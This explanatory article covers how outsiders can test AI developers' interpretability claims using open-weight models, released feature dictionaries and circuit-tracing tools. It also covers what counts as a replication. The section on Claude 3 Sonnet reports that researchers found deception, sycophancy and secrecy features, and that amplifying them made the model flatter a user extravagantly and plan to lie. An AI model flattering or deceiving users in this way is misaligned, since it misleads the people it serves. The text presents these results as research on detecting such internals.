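# Checking developers' interpretability claims with released models and feature dictionaries

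## Closed models, open models and the tools that were released

Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, converts text into long lists of numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and ends with a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Researchers want to know what the numbers in the middle represent and which of them cause a given answer. They hope to use that knowledge to catch errors or deception that the text alone doesn't reveal. Many of the best-known findings come from the companies that build the models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

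Whether outsiders can check a finding depends largely on whether the model is open or closed. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, called weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model, record every number it computes and change those numbers midway. A closed model stays on its developer's machines. Customers use it through an app or an API, a connection through which programs send text and get text back, and can't see the numbers computed in between. So when a developer reports a concept inside a closed model, or a chain of steps that led to an answer, readers have little besides the paper to go on. They can't test the concept on a new sentence, or switch it off to see whether the answer changes.

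### Looking inside a model and changing what is there

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, gives "Austin" a probability of 0.441, far higher than any other token. The prompt never mentions Texas. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model works out the state first or has only learned in training to produce "Austin" when "Dallas" and "capital" appear close together.

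Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers. After each layer, every token of the prompt has a list of 2,304 numbers, called its activation at that layer. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

An activation is thus a point in a space with 2,304 dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that researchers take to represent one concept and that is active on few inputs. If Gemma has a Texas feature, activations extend far in that direction when the text is about Texas and stay close to zero along it for most other text. Most neurons, the single numbers in the list, respond to many unrelated things, although researchers once hoped each would have one meaning. Features can still be separable because a model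 uses only a few concepts at a time. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) gives the example that relativity is relevant to a question about Einstein and eggs are relevant to a text about omelettes, but relativity is rarely relevant to the text about omelettes.

The easiest way to check whether a model's activations contain information about Texas is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. A researcher collects activations for a few hundred prompts about Texan cities and a few hundred about Californian ones, then trains the probe to separate the two groups. If it also separates prompts it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the state. This doesn't show that the model uses that information to pick its answer. To test that, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

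Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, wrote the operation as

h′ = h + αd

where h is the original activation, d the feature's direction and α the strength of the push. A positive α amplifies the concept and a negative one suppresses it, and the model then carries on computing from the altered numbers. In one of the team's cases a Qwen model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team found a strongly active Chinese-language feature, suppressed it, and got an answer in English.

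Ablation removes a component or direction, usually by setting its value to zero, to see what the model loses. If ablating the Texas feature left "Austin" as likely as before, that would be evidence against the claim that the model uses an intermediate Texas step. Activation patching uses two prompts. The researcher runs the model on the question about Oakland, saves the activation at one token and layer, and pastes it into the same place in the run about Dallas. If the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento, that place carried the information about the state. Patching doesn't require features, so a researcher can use it to locate information before knowing how the model represents it.

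Hanna and colleagues ran a stronger version of these tests on Gemma. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 at the Dallas token and set California features, which they had found with the Oakland prompt, to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.303. Multiplying by −4 is a much larger change than ablation, which multiplies by zero. The experiment therefore shows that these features can control the answer, but it is much weaker evidence of how much they contribute when the model runs unmodified.

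### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Probes need a concept that someone has picked in advance. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, finds its own. It is a small network, separate from the language model, that researchers train to rebuild the model's activations from a few active features out of a large set. The whole set that it learns is a feature dictionary. For an activation x the SAE computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

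x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line encodes: it turns x into a code f, with one number per feature, and the function σ forces most of those numbers to zero. The second line decodes: it adds up the directions of the active features, which are the columns of W_dec, each in proportion to its number in f. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to make the following quantity small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active features)

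The left-hand term is the reconstruction error and the right-hand term the sparsity penalty, with λ setting the price of each extra feature.

Suppose activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three features: Texas with direction (1, 0), capital cities with (0, 1), and basketball with (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, with both offsets at zero. The activation x = (4, 0.5) then scores 4 on Texas, 0.5 on capital cities and 2.8 on basketball. Suppose training has given the features thresholds of 1, 1 and 3, below which a score counts as zero. Only Texas remains active, so the code is (4, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (4, 0), with a squared error of 0.25. The loss also adds λ for each active feature, so at λ = 0.5 it comes to 0.75. Using capital cities as well would reconstruct x perfectly but give a loss of 1.0, so training favors the sparser, slightly wrong answer.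 At λ = 0.1 the losses are 0.35 with one feature and 0.2 with two, so training favors using both. The features a dictionary contains therefore depend partly on λ, which the researcher chooses.

The JumpReLU design, which Google DeepMind uses, applies thresholds of this kind. TopK dictionaries keep the k highest scores and discard the rest. Early SAEs zeroed only negative scores and used an L1 penalty, which is a penalty on the sum of the feature values, to push the small ones down.

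Real dictionaries are far larger and never rebuild the activation exactly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes measurements of 44 released dictionaries on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. One dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B left about 23 percent of the variance unexplained with an average of 38 features active. A less sparse version left about 19 percent unexplained. A model may therefore have a feature that an outsider doesn't find in such a dictionary.

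The features also come without names. Someone has to read the texts on which a feature is most active and guess the concept, and in practice a second language model does most of the guessing. The same feature can get different labels from different methods. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a Gemma feature that an older procedure had explained as a mix of locations, political words and code. A newer procedure, which also uses the tokens the feature makes more likely, labelled it "cities".

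A transcoder describes a step of the model's computation, whereas an SAE describes what is present at one point. It learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, again through a few active features. In the toy case, suppose the MLP receives (4, 0.5) and outputs (0, 2). An SAE's Texas feature reads and writes along the same direction, (1, 0). A transcoder feature can read 4 along (1, 0) and write half of that along (0, 1), the capital-cities direction, giving (0, 2). A skip transcoder adds a linear path from input to output, so the features don't have to represent the simple part of the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads at one layer and can write to several later ones. Because the connections between transcoder features are tractable, researchers can chain the features into an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced which on the way to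 the output for one prompt.

### What developers and others released

Until mid-2024, the largest dictionaries were trained on closed models. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) lists Anthropic's for Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million features at the middle layer, and OpenAI's for GPT-4, with up to 16 million at one late layer. OpenAI did release dictionaries for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but outsiders had to train their own for anything more modern.

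Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) explained that training full sets of dictionaries costs too much for most researchers outside industry, and that earlier work on proprietary models was hard for others to build on. They trained SAEs at three points in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and at three layers of the 27B model. The SAEs contain more than 30 million features in total, though they noted that many probably overlap. They also published most dictionaries at several levels of sparsity. This may be the most useful part for an outside checker, because a finding that appears at one level but not the next is suspect.

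Llama Scope followed in October 2024 from a group led at Fudan University in Shanghai. It contains 256 dictionaries for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, covering four points in each of 32 layers at two sizes. The group trained them on SlimPajama, a public text collection, so an outsider with enough hardware could retrain them and check whether the same features appear. Nobody outside Google can do quite the same for Gemma's dictionaries, because DeepMind trained them on text from the same distribution as Gemma's own pretraining data, which is not public.

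Anthropic, a developer of closed models, released a method for circuit tracing on 29 May 2025. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) announced circuit-tracer, a library that draws attribution graphs for open-weight models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, members of Anthropic's fellowship programme, wrote it with two Anthropic researchers as mentors. A user supplies a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt, gets a graph, and can then change feature values to test hypotheses drawn from the graph. The library can run Gemma 2 2B on the free processors of Google's Colab service. At launch Anthropic had used it to study Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and by November 2025 Hanna and colleagues had added transcoders for Alibaba's Qwen3 models up to 14B.

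Gemma Scope 2 came out on 19 December 2025 and covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), describes it as, to the company's knowledge, the largest open-source release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. The technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), lists SAEs and single-layer transcoders for every layer of every size, but cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models, although the announcement promises "a full suite of tools" for the whole family. Anyone who wants to repeat Anthropic's circuit work with cross-layer transcoders on a larger Gemma 3 model has to train them. Every dictionary has a version for the chat-tuned model, whereas the first Gemma Scope had such versions only for a few layers of the 9B model. The chat-tuned versions matter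 because developers' claims about Claude or GPT-4o mostly concern assistants, while the first open dictionaries mostly covered base models.

In 2026 Alibaba's Qwen Team released 14 sets of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The SAEs cover every layer but only the residual stream, and only one of the seven models is a chat-tuned version. According to Alibaba Cloud, the team trained them on 0.5 billion tokens from the models' pretraining data, while Lieberum and colleagues used between 4 and 16 billion tokens for each SAE. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) accompanies SAEs that outsiders trained on public text for the chat-tuned Qwen3 models. These also cover attention and MLP outputs.

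| Release | Date | Open-weight models | Contents | Developer's document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B (all layers), 27B (three layers) | More than 400 SAEs, over 2,000 with all sparsity levels; about 16,000 to 1 million features each; transcoders for 2B | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B (all layers) | 256 dictionaries, transcoders included; 32,000 or 128,000 features each | He and colleagues |
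| circuit-tracer | May 2025 | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B; Qwen3 0.6B to 14B by November 2025 | Code for attribution graphs and interventions, with transcoders | Hanna and colleagues |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, raw and chat-tuned | SAEs and transcoders at all layers, about 16,000 to 1 million features; cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B | McDougall and colleagues |
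| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | 14 sets of SAEs, residual stream only; 32,000 to 128,000 features each | The Qwen Team |

Most people meet these releases through Neuronpedia, a website created by Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer. Anthropic is among its supporters. Visitors can look up a feature, read the texts that activate it, steer a model with it or request an attribution graph without downloading anything. About two weeks after the launch of circuit tracing, Lin reported that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (January 2026) reported in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that the site had more than 64 million Gemma Scope 2 features across ten models. They also reported that circuit-tracer now works with any model in the widely used Transformers format, provided the user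 writes a short mapping and has transcoders for the model.

The collection has kept growing, largely through people who don't work for the developers. By late November 2026 Neuronpedia's catalogue included SAEs by the independent researcher David Chanin for Google's Gemma 4 and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, by Andy Arditi for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, and by the company Goodfire for Llama 3.3 70B, one of the largest models on the list. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* entry, which comes from a fork of the project, also lists a cross-layer transcoder for gpt-oss 20B among its supported models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) adds an open library for training such transcoders. The original transcoders leave attention out of the graphs. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, described an extension by the Fudan group that adds it, though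 so far Neuronpedia has this only for Qwen3 1.7B.

### What a reader can do with a published claim

When a developer makes a claim about a closed model and releases only a paper, outsiders have to reconstruct the method from it. When Anthropic published its 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, both the model and its dictionary of 34 million features were proprietary. Readers could train a dictionary on an open model, or wait for someone else to do so, and look there for similar features. If the search fails, it is hard to tell why, because the model, the dictionary and the details of the procedure all differ from Anthropic's.

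Checking is easier when a developer keeps its model closed but releases the method for open ones. Circuit tracing is the clearest case. Neuronpedia displays the graphs from Anthropic's paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku next to graphs for Gemma. Visitors can click through both, but for Haiku they see only prompts that Anthropic chose, and they can't draw new graphs or turn features off. On Gemma they can draw graphs and turn features off, using Anthropic's code. This removes most or all of the doubt about the method, but it remains uncertain whether the two models work alike. McDougall and colleagues, for example, list as an open problem whether Gemma 3 4B adds numbers with an algorithm like the one Anthropic found. Anthropic's newer tools follow the same pattern. Neuronpedia has pages for the Jacobian Lens, part of Anthropic's 2026 work on a "global workspace" in language models, and for its natural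 language autoencoders, which translate activations into text. The models available on those pages are open.

Claims about open models are the easiest to check, because anyone can re-run the analysis on the same model. Anthropic has made such claims too, including about the Assistant Axis, a direction it connects with a chatbot's default character. The public demonstration runs on Llama 70B, and Chanin and colleagues invited readers to try to break it. The Qwen Team's claims about its Chinese-language feature can also be checked this way, since the team published both the models and the dictionaries. However, the team trained its SAEs on in-house data and filtered out extremely large activations, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* notes that the exact cutoff isn't specified. Outsiders can therefore test what a published Qwen feature does but can't fully reproduce the training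 that produced it.

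## What counts as replicating an interpretability claim on a different model

When outsiders test a claim about a closed model on an open one, whether the result counts for or against the claim depends on what else differs from the original study and which part of the claim they tested.

### Re-runs, cross-model replications and extensions

A re-run repeats an analysis on the same model with the same materials, and can uncover coding errors or faulty data. A cross-model replication tests whether a claim about one model holds for another. An extension varies something the original study held fixed, such as the form of the prompts, to find where the effect stops.

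Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues did all three in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025). They started from a 2024 study by Ortu and colleagues of how a model chooses between a fact it learned in training and a false statement in its prompt. For example, a model can continue the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" with Apple or Google. Ortu and colleagues had reported that a few attention heads largely decide the outcome. A head is one of several units that work in parallel in a layer's attention step, each drawing on earlier tokens in its own pattern.

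The re-run used the original models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, and revealed a flaw in the data. Ortu and colleagues had said they kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, but GPT-2 small ranked the right answer first on just 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. The main findings held after Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts properly. When they strengthened two attention heads in GPT-2 small fivefold, the share of factual answers rose from 5 to 46 percent, close to the original rise from 4 to 50 percent.

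The cross-model replication used Llama 3.1 8B. The fact and the false statement competed there too, but no small group of heads determined the outcome, and the same kind of intervention raised factual answers only from 15 to 22 percent. The extension changed the prompts. When the second sentence became a question, GPT-2 small gave the fact about half the time without any change to its heads. Strengthening the two heads put factual answers ahead in only three topic categories, including cars and computers. Product names in those categories often contain the maker's name, as in "Honda Aviator", so part of the original result came from the choice of prompts. A replication on another model with the same prompts could have repeated that mistake.

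Outsiders can't repeat an experiment on a closed model, so they have to go straight to testing the claim on a different one. Earp and Trafimow (2015), in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, argue that it makes little sense to test a theory under new conditions before anyone has checked the finding it is supposed to explain.

*What is replication?* (Nosek and Errington, 2020) sets a stricter standard, defining a replication as a study for which any outcome would be diagnostic evidence about the earlier claim. If a negative result wouldn't lower the researcher's confidence in the claim, the study is a generalizability test. Many studies on open models are generalizability tests by this definition, since a developer can always reply that Claude is larger or was trained differently. The equivalent in ecology is repeating a study in a different species,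 which *The role of replication studies in ecology* calls "quasireplication".

How much a failed replication matters depends on the scope of the claim. If Anthropic writes only that Claude 3 Sonnet has a certain feature, the feature's absence from Gemma doesn't contradict that, though it would count against a claim that language models in general have the feature.

### The parts of a claim

A headline claim usually combines several statements, and a replication can support some but not others. In a hypothetical example, a developer reports that its model has a flattery feature, that this feature makes the model praise users' work, and that the feature is stronger in larger models. Most published claims contain the same kinds of statements.

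| Part of the claim | In the invented case | What an outsider needs on an open model |
|---|---|---|
| The method works | The dictionary yields features that people can interpret | A dictionary of similar quality, and a baseline such as single neurons |
| The representation exists | A direction is active on flattering text and little else | A direction with the same pattern on new texts |
| It causes the behaviour | Suppressing the feature reduces flattery | Steering or ablation, and an equally strong push in a random direction for comparison |
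| It is common or strong | The feature accounts for most of the model's flattery | Measurements on a broad sample of ordinary prompts |
| It grows with scale | Larger models show the effect more strongly | The same test on several sizes of one model family |
| It means what the authors say | The feature stands for flattery and not for a friendly tone | Texts in which the two come apart, such as friendly but harsh criticism |

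Outsiders tend to test first whether a representation exists, since they only need to record activations. The fourth part, how often the mechanism operates in ordinary use, is easier to overlook. A developer can show a striking intervention on ten prompts without measuring this, and an outsider who repeats the ten prompts hasn't measured it either.

Much of the disagreement about published claims is about which part of a claim an experiment has tested. In the dispute over whether models plan a rhyme before writing the line, an experiment can find a representation of the rhyme word early in the line without showing that it shapes the words in between. When a model seems to notice a concept that researchers have injected, the result is hard to interpret because the injection might simply make the model more likely to answer yes.

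Labels are also unreliable because they depend on which texts researchers compared, a point Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If the honest examples in a dataset also happen to be the formal ones, the data fit "honesty" and "formality" equally well. Two teams can then name the same kind of direction differently, or use one name for different directions.

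### When two models share a mechanism

Even if a part of the claim seems to hold on an open model, it may be unclear whether the two models do the same thing in the same way. Head 7 of layer 10 in one model has no natural counterpart in another, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes along which mechanisms in two models may correspond:

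- Functional: components in both models do the same job, wherever they are.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training, for example after 2 billion tokens.
- Positional: they occupy the same layer, or the same relative depth, such as the middle of the network.
- Relational: they connect to other components in the same way, for example by sitting in the layer right after heads of a certain type.
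- Configurational: they correspond to a similar region or shape in the space of weights or activations.

Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary for saying that two circuits implement the same function. Agreement on the other axes adds confidence that the match isn't superficial.

He tested two of the axes on a very simple mechanism, the 1-back head, which attends from each token to the one immediately before it. His models came from Pythia, an open family with published snapshots from training. He took four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each in nine versions that differ only in random seed, the random numbers that determine the starting weights. He ran every version at 16 points in training on a set of ten English stories, and scored each head h on each sentence of n tokens by

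R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed over i from 2 to n

where A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of its attention that the head directs from token i to the token before it. A head that always looked one token back would score 1.

In all four model sizes, strong 1-back attention emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion of 300 billion tokens. A single curve with training step as its only input explained 95 percent of the variance in each version's highest score. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached higher peaks.

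The location varied much more. In the 14M model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Locations agreed little across model sizes, apart from some sign of a peak in the middle layers. All the models shared training data, and models of the same size shared an architecture, so this is about as favourable a case for agreement as a researcher could arrange. Trott measured only where the heads attend and didn't test whether the models rely on them, so the functional axis remained open.

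If an outsider looks in another model for a feature at the depth where Anthropic found it in Claude and finds nothing, the feature may be at a different depth, so the search has to cover other layers before a negative result means much. Outsiders can't make developmental comparisons with Claude, which require snapshots from its training, or most configurational comparisons, which require its weights. With only the developer's paper, they can compare function, relative position and, where the paper includes a circuit, the relations between components.

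### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

The tests on the two models also have to be of the same kind. Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers often draw causal conclusions that their evidence can't support. They use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Its three levels are association, intervention and counterfactual. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

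Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate the levels. A probe that predicts refusals from a layer's activations shows only that refusal can be decoded there, since earlier layers may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the answer.

If researchers change a model's activations and it refuses more often, they can claim that the intervention changes refusal under the conditions they tested. They would need more evidence to claim that they have found the only refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

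A counterfactual question is about a single case, such as which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt where a jailbreak succeeded. An answer holds for that one run, and extending it to other prompts requires a model of how the parts interact. Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims unverifiable at present. But their line between intervention and counterfactual is less sharp for neural networks than for patients in a drug trial, because a researcher can run the identical prompt with and without the change. They list as an open question when activation patching amounts to a counterfactual test.

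The difference between sufficient and necessary matters more in practice. Patching can show that changing a set of components is enough to change the answer, but changing other components might do the same. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An exhaustive search found 85 different circuits that each reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They also tested two different algorithms as explanations and found that both matched perfectly, with 159 ways of mapping them onto the neurons.

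Nobody can search a large model exhaustively, so it is unknown whether large models have as many circuits for one behaviour as small models do. If two teams find different circuits for the same behaviour, both may be right. The second finding contradicts the first only if the first team claimed that its circuit was the only one.

Such claims are common, at least in wording. In a pilot study of 50 papers and 186 claims, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5 percent of the claims used language that can imply more than the method establishes. Circuit papers did so most often. The percentage is uncertain because Claude Opus 4.5 made the initial annotations under human oversight, and when seven language models repeated the exercise with a fixed prompt, their figures ranged from 34 to 66 percent. Joshi and colleagues also classify "encodes" inconsistently, placing it at the counterfactual level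 in their codebook but giving "X encodes Y" as an example of association in their checklist for authors. They warn against reading the result as evidence that the papers' findings are unreliable.

Replicating a causal claim requires an intervention on the open model. If a developer changed its model's behaviour by steering a feature, outsiders who only use a probe to find a similar feature in the open model have replicated the finding that the representation exists, but they have not tested the causal claim.

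### Why a replication can fail

A cross-model replication can fail even when the developer's claim is true. Earp and Trafimow explain that researchers derive a prediction from a claim together with auxiliary assumptions, so a failed prediction shows only that the claim or at least one of the assumptions is false. On open models, the assumptions most likely to be false are that the model is capable enough, that its post-training resembles the original model's, that the dictionary is good, and that the method is equivalent.

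When a replication fails, the easiest explanation to check is that the open model lacks the capability. If it doesn't show the behaviour, it has no mechanism for outsiders to find. Dotsinski and colleagues had this problem when they tested GPT-2 small on a second dataset. The model answered only about 500 of 8,346 prompts correctly, and 228 remained after further filtering. A replicator should report how well the open model performs the task before looking inside it. Testing several sizes of one model family also helps, because if the effect is absent at 1 billion parameters and present at 27 billion, the smaller model's weakness explains the earlier failure.

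Post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can create or remove the behaviour being tested. Gemma Scope 2 has dictionaries for the raw and chat-tuned versions of each model, so an outsider can run the same test on both. If the results differ, post-training matters. If the claim replicates on neither version, post-training might still be the reason, because Google's post-training differs from Anthropic's.

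If a concept is missing from the dictionary's features, but a probe on the full activations detects it or patching those activations changes the answer, the dictionary missed something that the model has. Where a release includes dictionaries of other sizes and sparsity levels, trying them gives the same kind of evidence with little extra work.

A replicator can check whether a changed method is to blame by first trying it on a case with a known answer. If the method can't detect an effect that other methods have established in the same open model, its failure on the new claim is weak evidence against that claim. Dotsinski and colleagues located the important heads in Llama with the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into token predictions as though they came from the last layer. Earlier work had suggested that the logit lens is unreliable in larger models. They concluded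 that either the method had missed the specialized heads or Llama doesn't concentrate the work in a few heads.

Changing the method doesn't necessarily make a replication worse. Earp and Trafimow discuss a psychology experiment in which students used stopwatches to time how fast participants walked out of a laboratory. A later team did not find the original effect, and its result was more credible because it timed people with laser beams, which are more accurate.

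The case against the original claim gets stronger as these other explanations are ruled out and as more replications fail on capable models from different developers. The best evidence is showing that something else produces the developer's result. For example, if pushing the activations in a random direction changes the behaviour as much as the published feature does, the experiment gives no reason to attribute the change to the feature.

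Sometimes the replicators and the original author are both right. Nosek and Errington recount the case of Otto Loewi, whose experiments on frogs showed that nerves communicate by releasing chemicals. Loewi and others later failed to repeat the result, because he had first used winter frogs and the later experiments were on summer frogs, whose hearts respond differently to the chemical. Claude and Gemma may differ in some equally important way that nobody has yet identified. But a developer could give that explanation for any failed replication, which is why Nosek and Errington want researchers to commit, before they see the result, to what each outcome would mean.

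### Why a success can mislead

A replication can also succeed for the wrong reason. *The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices* argues that, in psychology, a prediction may come true because an auxiliary assumption is false, even if the theory is wrong.

Loose matching criteria can make a claim appear to replicate by chance. If outsiders search a dictionary of one million features for one that matches a published concept, and an irrelevant feature passes their test one time in 10,000, they should expect about 100 matches by luck alone. Finding a similar feature is therefore weak evidence unless the search had a strict threshold or the feature passed a second test on texts not used in the search.

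Missing controls can also undermine a replication. Joshi and colleagues cite work showing that automatic feature explanations can score well even on random structure, so a good score means little without a comparison such as an untrained network. Steering needs to be compared with an equally strong push in a random direction, and a probe needs a dataset in which the concept doesn't coincide with something simpler, such as the length of the text. For example, reusing the Honda Aviator prompts on a new model could have seemed to confirm that factual knowledge is located at the subject of the sentence, when the subject often contained the maker's name.

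### How far one result should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a replication on a reader's confidence. As an illustration, a reader starts out 60 percent confident in a claim about a closed model. If the claim is true, a test on a certain open model has only a 50 percent chance of showing the effect, because the two models differ. If the claim is false, the test still has a 10 percent chance of showing the effect, through luck or some flaw.

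A replication can succeed because the claim is true and the effect shows, with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, or because the claim is false and the effect shows anyway, with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. After a success, the reader's confidence in the claim should be 0.30 / 0.34, or 88 percent. The probability that the claim is true and the replication fails is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the probability that the claim is false and the replication fails is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. After a failure, the reader's confidence should be 0.30 / 0.66, or 45 percent.

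If the open model is so weak that a true claim shows up only 20 percent of the time, a failure lowers confidence only from 60 to 57 percent. A loose criterion makes successes less informative. If a false claim passes 40 percent of the time, a success on the capable model raises confidence only from 60 to 65 percent.

| Illustrative test | Chance of success if the claim is true | Chance of success if it is false | Confidence after a success | Confidence after a failure |
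|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable open model, strict criterion | 50% | 10% | 88% | 45% |
| Weak open model, strict criterion | 20% | 10% | 75% | 57% |
| Capable open model, loose criterion | 50% | 40% | 65% | 56% |

Confidence in a claim falls further with each failed replication. Earp and Trafimow multiply the odds that a finding is true by a factor for each new result. In their example, an admirer of the original researcher starts with odds of 50 to 1 in favour of a finding. After ten failed replications of varying quality, the odds are 0.54 to 1, slightly against it. In the illustration above, about five failures on weak models lower confidence as much as one failure on the capable model.

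This multiplication assumes that the failures are independent. If ten teams look for a feature in the same Gemma dictionary, their failures aren't independent, because all ten will fail if the dictionary lacks the feature. Together, their results deserve little more weight than a single failure, and a test with another dictionary or model family would add more evidence than an eleventh attempt with the same dictionary.

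### Four verdicts

In their pilot study, Joshi and colleagues coded each claim as replicated, partially replicated, failed or not attempted. A similar scale works for developers' claims if it counts only sound tests. A test is sound if the open model shows the behaviour the claim is about, the evidence is the kind the claim requires (an intervention for a causal claim), and a control would expose a chance result. A negative result counts only if the method has also detected a known effect. The central part of a claim is what the developer's headline asserts.

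- Confirmed: at least one sound outside test supports the central part at about the strength the developer reported, and no sound outside test of any part disagrees.
- Qualified: at least one sound outside test supports the central part, but sound tests also show that the effect is weaker or narrower than the developer reported, that it is absent from some capable models, or that another part of the claim fails.
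- Contradicted: outside researchers have run at least one sound test of the central part, and none supports it.
- Untested: no outside researcher has run a sound test of the central part. This includes claims that outsiders have tried to check only on models too weak to show the behaviour.

When a claim is about a closed model such as Claude, these verdicts describe only the results on open models. The claim may be true or false of Claude whichever verdict it receives.

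## Features in Claude 3 Sonnet and what open dictionaries showed about them

By early 2024 researchers had used sparse autoencoders to find readable features in small models, including a one-layer model that Anthropic had studied, but they did not know whether the method would work on a commercial model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that it worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that March. "Monosemanticity" refers to features having a single meaning.

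### What Anthropic reported

The team trained three dictionaries on the residual stream at Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Over a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2 percent of the features in the smallest dictionary never became active, compared with 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest. Only about 12 million of the largest dictionary's 34 million features were therefore active at any point in the sample.

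To measure interpretability, the team had Claude 3 Opus explain 100 randomly chosen features and 100 randomly chosen neurons, then predict the activations of each on new text. On average, the features scored significantly higher than the neurons.

The evidence that features are abstract comes mostly from case studies. One feature responded to the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python code and to similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs. Forcing this feature to three times its maximum value on correct code made Claude produce an error message. Forcing it to minus five times its maximum on faulty code made Claude give the result that correct code would have produced. Another feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, was the most active one on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about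 the bridge in languages including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary's training data contained only text.

Templeton and colleagues also found features for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy (excessive flattery) and biological weapons. When they set a sycophancy feature to five times its maximum, Claude told a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" that they were an unmatched genius. When they set a secrecy feature to the same strength, Claude planned to lie to the user. As with the Texas features in Gemma, values this extreme don't show what the features do in ordinary use. The team cautioned that a model can contain information about lies without lying, and that the work doesn't show that any feature is useful for safety.

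The team also did not claim to have found every feature. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60 percent of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended on how often it appeared in the training data. The team estimated that finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion working features. They thought that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take more computing than training Claude did.

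### Readable features in Gemma

Open dictionaries reproduce the basic result. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) examined a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which has about 1 million features, as many as Anthropic's smallest dictionary. They sampled 10,000 features and kept the 2,061 that had at least 15 activating texts in a sample of 2 million tokens and still responded to shortened versions of those texts. Of these, 1,347 (65 percent) had an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9. The filter removed about four fifths of the sampled features, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour simpler ones.

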